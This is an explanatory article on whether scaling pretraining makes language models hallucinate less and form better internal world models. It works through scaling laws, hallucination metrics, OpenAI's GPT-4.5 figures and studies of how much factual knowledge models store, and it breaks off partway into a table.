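# Does scaling pretraining reduce hallucination and improve language models' internal world models?

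## What do pretraining, hallucination and world model mean, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. The first and largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. Developers have put more and more computing power into this stage, and some have argued that doing so makes models state fewer falsehoods and gives them a more accurate internal picture of the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued this when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what "falsehood" and "internal picture" mean, because researchers measure both in more than one way.

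### Pretraining and scaling laws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney", since some people write that by mistake. During pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the model to make the token that actually comes next in the corpus slightly more probable. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the corpus supplies only examples of fluent language, without labels saying which statements are true or false.

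Scaling pretraining means increasing three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Developers count training data in tokens. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, roughly six per parameter for each token.

Researchers track the results of pretraining with a measure of prediction error called the loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when predicting the next token, then average these values. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

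A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve, L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant. Each doubling of the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute is about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by roughly 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Returns diminish faster if developers enlarge the model without adding data, or add data without enlarging the model.

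Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the picture with more than 400 further training runs. Their equation has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As they grow, the two fractions shrink but E stays the same. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which would remain even for an ideal predictor, since a writer could often have chosen a different next word. The equation implied that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, and that they had been building models too large for the data they used. To check this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training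 tokens.

These equations are empirical fits, and they become less accurate the further they are extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla equation predicted the loss of large runs less well as the gap in compute between those runs and the ones used to fit it widened. More important for truthfulness, the loss is an average over every token, from commas to dates of birth, and the equation has no term for whether a statement is true.

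Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following requests. All later training is called post-training, and includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model fitted to their judgements scores highly. Almost every chatbot in public use has gone through both pretraining and post-training. A large chatbot and a small one therefore usually differ in their post-training as well as in their amount of pretraining, and it can be hard to tell which caused a difference in their results.

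### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Other failures look similar but have different causes. A model may contradict a document the user supplied, for instance by writing that a company beat its revenue forecast when the article it is summarizing says the company missed it. Researchers often call this an intrinsic hallucination, and use "extrinsic" for false claims that the supplied text neither supports nor refutes. A model can misreport a document about a company it has never encountered before, so intrinsic hallucinations are weak evidence about which facts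 it learned in pretraining.

Reasoning errors are a separate category because a better procedure can fix them without new facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The question already contained all the information needed. However, Kalai and colleagues classify letter-counting errors as intrinsic hallucinations, so the boundary between the two categories is not firm.

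Researchers also disagree about what a statement has to contradict to count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built at Meta, judges a model against its training data and the user's input, and treats factual correctness as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. Under the *HalluLens* definition, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination. This distinction is useful to an engineer looking for the source of an error. But the user ends up with a false belief in either case, so comparing answers with the facts is a better way to test whether scale makes models more truthful.

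In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the competing usages by asking anyone who measures hallucination to specify a "reference world", which could be a source document, a database, the real world, or the rules of a game. If a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, the reply is wrong relative to the passage but correct relative to the real world. They would also reserve the word for cases where the model's internal picture is wrong, and exclude cases where the model is uncertain but its training rewarded confident answers. This restriction is hard to apply because the user sees the same false sentence in both cases, and their own formal definition counts any output with at least one false claim as a hallucination.

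### Accuracy, wrong answers and guessing

The usual test for hallucination is a long list of short factual questions, each with one correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a widely used test of this kind, in which a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response counts as not attempted, or as an abstention, when the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

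Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives wrong answers, because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" lower it equally. Two other measures count only wrong answers. The wrong-answer rate is their share of all questions asked. The guessing rate is their share of the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

Suppose that three models take the same test of 100 questions:

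| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 12 | 40% | 48% | 80% (48 of 60) |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% | 12% | 20% (12 of 60) |
| C | 70 | 24 | 6 | 70% | 24% | 80% (24 of 30) |

A and B have equal accuracy, but A gives four times as many false answers because it guesses at most of the questions that B leaves unanswered.

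Now let C be a larger successor to A. Its wrong-answer rate is half of A's, and its developer could fairly announce that hallucinations have fallen by 50%. But C is exactly as likely as A to produce a falsehood when it lacks the right answer. It has fewer gaps in its knowledge and treats the remaining ones just as badly. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

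More knowledge lowers the first factor, and declining to answer more often when knowledge is missing lowers the second. A claim that scaling reduces hallucination could refer to either factor, and evidence that scaling lowers one does not show that it lowers the other.

Sources use "hallucination rate" for both measures. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. It reports that on SimpleQA, its model o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and a wrong-answer rate of 75%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had 22% and 26%. The corresponding guessing rates are about 99% and 33%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for the guessing rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's 6,000-question test with that definition, and the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), keeps it.

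Journalists have mixed the two up. One news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the firm's rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those cannot both be shares of all the questions. If the 88% is a guessing rate, it applies only to the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which means the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. That fits its overall score of 13, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

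Each measure has a weakness. The wrong-answer rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The guessing rate gives no credit for knowledge, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect 0%. The firm's combined score only partly fixes this, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth of the 36 they first tested. Results also depend on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues warn models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, and the same model could guess more often without that warning.

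A related property, calibration, is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Likewise, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. OpenAI points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily recognize that it should not answer a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration also doesn't guarantee honesty in conversation, because a model may correctly give its best answer a 10% chance of being right and still state it without any caveat.

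### Internal world models

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An internal world model is structure in those activations that corresponds to how things in the world are arranged or change. The term has a weak sense and a strong one, and much of the argument over whether language models "understand" anything comes from people switching between the two.

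In the weak sense, a language model has a world model if information about the world can be read from its activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple predictor that takes the activations as input and tries to recover, say, the latitude and longitude of a city named in the text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model worked it out or uses it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated a well-known experiment of this kind with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear together in a corpus. These vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in places' coordinates. Language models do considerably better, but a probe can evidently recover much of this information from word associations alone.

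*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out conditions that bring the definition closer to the strong sense. The structure should be learned, meaning that an equally simple predictor could not have read it directly from the input. It should be emergent, meaning that the task did not simply require it as output. It should also be causal, meaning that changing it changes what the model produces. The paper's example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when researchers fixed that unit at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) recounts a similar result for a model trained on move sequences from the board game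 Othello, where researchers could control the output by altering an internal representation of the board.

The strong sense also requires coherence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes suggested that their activations encoded the taxi's current location. But the models often allowed different onward journeys from the same intersection depending on the route taken to reach it, which a model with a consistent map would not do. The street maps that the team reconstructed from the models' output contained impossible streets and flyovers, and the models' route-finding broke down when the team introduced detours.

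Vafa and colleagues judge a model entirely by its output. Li and colleagues argue that output is not enough, because a lookup table could play perfect noughts and crosses without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. The two tests catch different faults, so a claim that a language model has a world model in the strong sense should pass both. The claim may also be only partly true. Li and colleagues note that the Othello network combines its board representation with brittle rules of thumb.

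### Why lower prediction error might help, and why it might not

There are good reasons to expect a model with lower loss to know more facts and keep better track of the situations it describes. The next word of a factual sentence often depends on the fact, so a model that predicts such words better must, on average, put more probability on the facts as people write them. The easiest way to predict a long game or story may be to keep track of the board or the characters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives this intuition some mathematical support. It proves that optimizing next-token prediction in a recurrent neural network, an older design than the one behind current chatbots, can yield text that closely imitates the corpus over long stretches. No program of limited size that examines a fixed number of consecutive tokens could distinguish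 the generated text from the corpus.

But text that resembles the corpus is not necessarily true. The corpus contains errors, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce some of them. Even a corpus without errors omits some facts. If a person's birthday never appears in the data, the best available prediction spreads the probability across all 365 days. If the model then outputs a date rather than "I don't know", the date will almost certainly be wrong.

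Low error also doesn't guarantee good internal structure. Vafa and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that always identifies exactly the legal next tokens has recovered those rules. But a model that is only nearly perfect may have recovered very little. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, and a model that picks a column at random every time. The model has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

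Even if scaling improved a model's internal world model, the model would not necessarily hallucinate less. Liu and colleagues observe that a model with an excellent world model can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. A model can also avoid hallucinating despite a poor world model, by abstaining.

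## What did OpenAI claim for GPT-4.5, and what do its figures show?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. In the model's system card, which describes its training and safety tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that scaling unsupervised learning "increases world model accuracy, decreases hallucination rates, and improves associative thinking". Unsupervised learning is OpenAI's other name for pretraining. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025), claims that scaling gave the model broader knowledge and a deeper understanding of the world, which in turn made it hallucinate less.

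OpenAI contrasted this with a second way of improving models, which it calls scaling reasoning. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini write out intermediate steps before answering, whereas GPT-4.5 answers straight away. The two approaches help with different tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, o3-mini scored 87.3% on its high setting and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o3-mini scored 15% and GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%. OpenAI expects the approaches to complement each other. According to the news site The Decoder, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that a model needs knowledge to build reasoning on.

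OpenAI's evidence on hallucination came from two tests: SimpleQA, which it had published a few months earlier, and PersonQA, which it keeps to itself.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the short questions in SimpleQA, each with a single answer that would not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The annotator kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and the team dropped it if the two annotators disagreed. This left 4,326 questions. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of them, the team estimated that about 3% had problems, such as ambiguous wording or contradictory sources.

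Because of this selection, the scores don't measure how often a chatbot errs in everyday use. The 37% wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA is for questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The selection might also have favoured new models over old ones, since nearly all the responses that annotators saw came from versions of GPT-4. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing models from Anthropic. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were hard for other models too.

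SimpleQA's grader, a version of ChatGPT, marks a wrong answer incorrect even if the model adds that it is unsure, so the wrong-answer rate includes some answers the model did not present as fact.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, also reports incorrect reference answers and a lot of repetition in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers made a cleaned and rebalanced version with 1,000 questions and ran 13 models on both. The models' combined scores changed by between −4.4 and +2.9 percentage points. GPT-4.5 was not among the 13, but these changes are much smaller than its lead over GPT-4o.

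### More knowledge, same guessing

OpenAI published the accuracy and the wrong-answer rate of four models. The other two columns follow by subtraction and division:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 100% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | 94% |

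GPT-4.5 gave 40% fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o. Nearly all of that improvement came from answering more questions correctly rather than declining to answer more often. Its wrong-answer rate was 37.1%, and would have been 37.5% if it had answered every question. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 99% of the time.

GPT-4o's abstention rate of exactly zero may be an artefact. Wei and colleagues earlier recorded 60.8% wrong answers and 1.0% abstentions for GPT-4o. These add up to the 61.8% hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI may have counted the abstentions as hallucinations. On the earlier figures, GPT-4o's guessing rate was 98%, practically the same as GPT-4.5's.

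The software developer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, noted that GPT-4.5's hallucination rate was not much better than o1's. Its accuracy was 15.5 percentage points higher, but its wrong-answer rate was only about 7 points lower, because o1 abstained more often. Of the questions o1 didn't answer correctly, it answered 83% wrongly and abstained on the rest. At that ratio, GPT-4.5's wrong-answer rate would have been about 31%.

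OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in earlier reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini answered about the same share of questions correctly (8.6% and 8.1%), but GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% incorrectly, compared with 63.4% for o1-mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help models like o1-mini recognize questions they can't answer. But o3-mini also reasons before answering and still guessed 94% of the time, so the effect isn't dependable.

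In the system card for two later models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI restated the general claim, writing that smaller models "have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". Wei and colleagues' results for Anthropic's Claude 3 family support the claim about knowledge but contradict the one about hallucination. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three models, answered 23.5% of the questions correctly, against 5.1% for Haiku, the smallest. But Opus answered 36.9% wrongly and Haiku only 19.6%, because Haiku declined to answer three quarters of the questions. Haiku's wrong-answer rate was also about half that of GPT-4.5, which answered twelve times as many questions correctly.

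### PersonQA

PersonQA consists of questions about people, with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI has not released the questions, and Simon Willison could find no further details about the test. The GPT-4.5 card gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| o1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

In the card, OpenAI does not make clear whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. It describes PersonQA as measuring "accuracy on attempted answers", which would exclude abstentions, but defines the hallucination rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated".

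Other OpenAI documents suggest that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, not just those attempted. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) used the same definition for a table covering both PersonQA and SimpleQA, and reported a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.60 for o1-mini. That is close to the share of all questions that o1-mini got wrong in the SimpleQA paper (63%), and far from the share of attempted questions it got wrong (89%). A later card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, defines the rate as "did the model answer the question incorrectly".

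The GPT-4.5 card also appears to give the wrong figures for GPT-4o. It lists an accuracy of 0.28 and a hallucination rate of 0.52, while the o1 card lists 0.50 and 0.30. The GPT-4.5 card's figures are exactly those that the o1 card gives for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model. OpenAI labelled the row as its most recent public update of GPT-4o, but a copying error is much more likely than a coincidence in both numbers. OpenAI may have corrected the row later, because a news article from that April, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), cites the GPT-4.5 card for a GPT-4o hallucination rate of 30%. By then, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter item on the release, had already reported that accuracy rose from 28% to 78%.

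If the o1 card's figures for GPT-4o are right and the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, GPT-4.5 was again wrong less often because it had learned more of the answers. But it was also more likely to guess when it couldn't answer correctly, doing so on 86% of those questions, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. It abstained on 3% of all questions, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. With the same accuracy but GPT-4o's guessing rate, GPT-4.5 would have had a hallucination rate of about 0.13 instead of 0.19.

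GPT-4.5's hallucination rate differs from o1's by one percentage point, which is too small to mean anything because OpenAI's own figures for o1 changed by more than that between documents. The o1 card gave o1 an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20, while the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, as quoted by Willison, gave 0.47 and 0.16.

### Why the comparison does not isolate scale

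The GPT-4.5 results compare finished products, which differ in many ways besides size, data and compute. A clean test of OpenAI's claim would compare several models that differed only in those three respects, before any post-training.

OpenAI's announcement lists some of the changes in GPT-4.5 besides more compute and data. They include "architecture and optimization innovations", meaning changes to the network's design and to how training adjusts the network. Post-training combined fine-tuning and RLHF with new techniques, including training on data derived from smaller models. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, and it published no results for the base model. The gain in accuracy might therefore come partly from a better design or better data, and the tendency to guess could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

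The size of the increase is not public either. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the research institute Ai2, estimated it in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post from the time of the release. He guessed that GPT-4.5 had about five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its training data, which would mean ten times the compute, and warned that the error bars were wide.

That estimate compares GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4, whereas OpenAI's factuality results compare it with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a later and cheaper model, and Lambert cites rumours that it used far fewer parameters for each token than GPT-4. A commenter on *On GPT-4.5*, a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that the original GPT-4 would have been the better baseline because it was a full-scale model with roughly a tenth of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI reported no factuality scores for the original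 GPT-4.

Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 answers, so a developer could probably raise a model's score by giving Wikipedia more weight in the training data, without making the model any larger. OpenAI's documents don't indicate whether it did this.

GPT-4.5's SimpleQA score is unlikely to come from having the test in its pretraining data. The Decoder reports that the model's knowledge ends in October 2023, about a year before OpenAI published SimpleQA. Developers can still tune a system to a benchmark without training on its questions. Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University quoted in NZCity's *OpenAI claims its newest chatbot GPT-4.5 should 'hallucinate less'* (2025), pointed out that they may choose whichever changes happen to raise the system's score.

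The safest reading is that GPT-4.5 recalled many more facts because of a combination of changes, of which OpenAI mainly advertised much more pretraining. Comparisons within model families make it plausible that size accounted for much of the improvement. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on SimpleQA and GPT-4o-mini 8.6%, and Opus did far better than Haiku. But developers do not disclose the sizes of these models or all the differences in their training, so these comparisons have some of the same weaknesses.

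### The missing measurement of a world model

OpenAI claimed that scaling improves "world model accuracy" as well as factual recall, but neither document gives a figure for world model accuracy. SimpleQA and PersonQA don't measure it, because both ask for isolated facts. A model could give the founding dates of Colombian towns without consistently representing where the towns are.

The rest of the evidence in OpenAI's announcement also concerned the model's output. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 53.6% for GPT-4o, and human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons. An improved world model might produce such results, but so might more memorized science or a more agreeable style. The announcement did not include probes of the model's activations or tests of its coherence.

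Remarks by the team that pretrained GPT-4.5 help explain why OpenAI made the claim anyway. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, collected quotations from a recorded discussion among them. One participant described pretraining as compression, a search for the shortest program that would account for everything people have written. Such a program would have to exploit real regularities in the world, so on this view a model with a lower loss should understand more. Another said that test loss falls predictably with scale and that a lower loss makes models more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The predictable fall in loss has been measured, but the effect on intelligence is an impression formed from using the models, and the GPT-4.5 release did not test it.

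### How outsiders read the release

Chen presented GPT-4.5 as confirmation that scaling still worked. According to The Decoder, he said that OpenAI projects each new model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for another tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI has not published those projections, so outsiders cannot check how closely the factuality results matched them.

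OpenAI wrote in the first version of the system card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but removed the sentence from the revised version. Many observers were unimpressed with the model. The Decoder observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as much smaller, did better in many areas. Lockwood called GPT-4.5 a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Futurism reported that Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, pointed to the errors GPT-4.5 still made.

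Daswin de Silva of La Trobe University, also quoted by NZCity, called the evaluation "flawed from the start", partly because OpenAI had devised the test and partly because people mostly use ChatGPT for longer pieces of writing. The second complaint is stronger, since Wei and colleagues say themselves that they don't know whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers, which may contain dozens of claims. The first applies better to PersonQA than to SimpleQA, which OpenAI released publicly and other developers can run.

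Other reviews were mixed. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz concluded that the model was neither an impressive advance in intelligence nor simply an expensive disappointment, and listed detailed knowledge among its strengths. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, had expected another round of scaling to have obvious effects. He found no clear jump in most of the capabilities researchers measure, but described the gains on SimpleQA as huge. He thought scaling still worked, and that GPT-4.5 was "ahead of its time" because its benefits would show once developers combined it with reasoning and other advances.

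Much of this disagreement arose because Chen was asking whether the model fell on the scaling curve, while the critics were asking whether the improvement was big enough to notice. Both could be right, because under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, even ten times the compute lowers the loss only modestly. A model can therefore match the forecast exactly and still feel much like the one before it. Factual recall does seem to have improved noticeably, since accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 24 points.

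## Why do larger models know more facts?

GPT-4.5 improved mainly by answering many more factual questions correctly, and OpenAI credited this largely to scale. The mechanism is fairly well understood. A model that answers without looking anything up has to store its facts in its parameters, the same numbers it uses for grammar and arithmetic, and a larger model has room for more of them. Which facts it learns depends heavily on how often each one appears in the training data.

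### How much a model can store

Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely, and identifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits. To measure how many bits a model can hold, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly, which rules out ordinary web text.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented people instead. A program gave each person a name and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, then turned these details into a short biography. The five details come to about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes from scratch on these biographies, with up to 20 million people in a dataset. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information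 it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of nearly four million of these people. The figure covers knowledge a model can use to answer questions, not sentences it can only recite. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

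Models of that size fall well short of this in practice, and the same experiments suggest why. A model stored 2 bits per parameter only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, it stored half as much. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from 100 exposures, although the loss was slight with 1,000. Adding a label to the useful text, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore make a model more knowledgeable without making it larger, by choosing and labelling its data better.

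Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of random tokens. Nothing in a random string helps to predict the next token, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorized it. The amount each model memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised capacity by only about a tenth.

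The two figures differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model had extracted from prose, while Morris and colleagues counted everything that helped it reproduce an exact string. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter therefore varies between experiments, but all three found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

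That capacity is tiny compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of that. In their experiments on real text, models memorized passages until they ran out of capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns. These patterns help with grammar and arithmetic, but a model can't use them to work out when a particular town was founded.

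### How often a fact appears

Researchers noticed that frequency matters before anyone measured capacity in this way. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in several quizzes, meaning those that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about Australia's capital, a relevant document would mention both Australia and Canberra. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were much more accurate on questions with many relevant documents, and the team presented evidence that the relationship was causal.

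Larger models learned more long-tail facts, which appear only rarely in the training data, but even the largest models were weak on them. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions about such facts.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a test called PopQA from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and recorded how popular each question's subject was. Models could reliably answer from memory only when the subject was popular.

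Both studies are several years old, and models have grown a great deal since. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has improved average performance, but failures on rare, specialized and culturally specific knowledge persist.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one equation in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", with 8.6 million published works, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. References are easy to check because software can compare the title, authors, year and journal with public databases.

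The models produced 8,913 references. Each one earned credit for details that matched a real publication and lost credit for details that contradicted it. The team multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. SourceVerify, a service co-founded by lead author Matthew Smith, did the checking, so his co-authors compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The two matched on 94% of ratings, and in that sample the service never passed an invented reference as real.

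The equation is:

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The logarithms are to base 10, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the equation to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. All 16 were dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

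The equation accounts for 60% of the variation among the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds the other 18%. Smith and colleagues also report 74% to 94% within individual families of models, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. These percentages are not comparable with the 60%, because they come from comparing each model's average score with its size, which removes the differences between topics, and because each family has only three to six models. The same method gives 79% for all 16 models.

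Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05 with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Gemma 3 27B, which has more than three times as many parameters as either, scored 0.22.

The errors in individual references varied with model size. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references for political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on every one of the 24 topics. Larger models more often retrieved a real paper but got the year or a co-author wrong, and the largest usually got everything right. Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median real paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

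### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the curve with an idea called superposition. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. It could read each fact without interference if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but it encounters far more facts than it has dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and when the model retrieves one fact it also picks up a little of many others.

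This interference is weaker in a larger model. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. The strength of a fact's signal depends on how often the fact appeared in training. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference, so even small models recall common facts, but only larger models have little enough interference to recall rare ones.

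The account fits the results, but Smith and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. They chose the logistic curve because it is simple and stays between 0 and 1, and other curves might fit as well. They did not have access to the models' training data, and the number of works on a topic is an ambiguous stand-in for it, since a larger literature repeats some facts more often but also contains more facts to learn. Because they compared existing models rather than training new ones, they can't rule out that larger models also had better data.

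### What a tenfold larger model gains

In the fitted formula, making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum inside the brackets, whereas making a topic's literature ten times larger adds only 0.46. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore improves recall as much as making the literature more than 1,600 times larger.

The gain in quality depends on where the model starts, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The equation gives these scores for the topic "climate change", with 1.2 million works, and for rural school dropout prevention, with 32:

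| Parameters | Climate change | Rural dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
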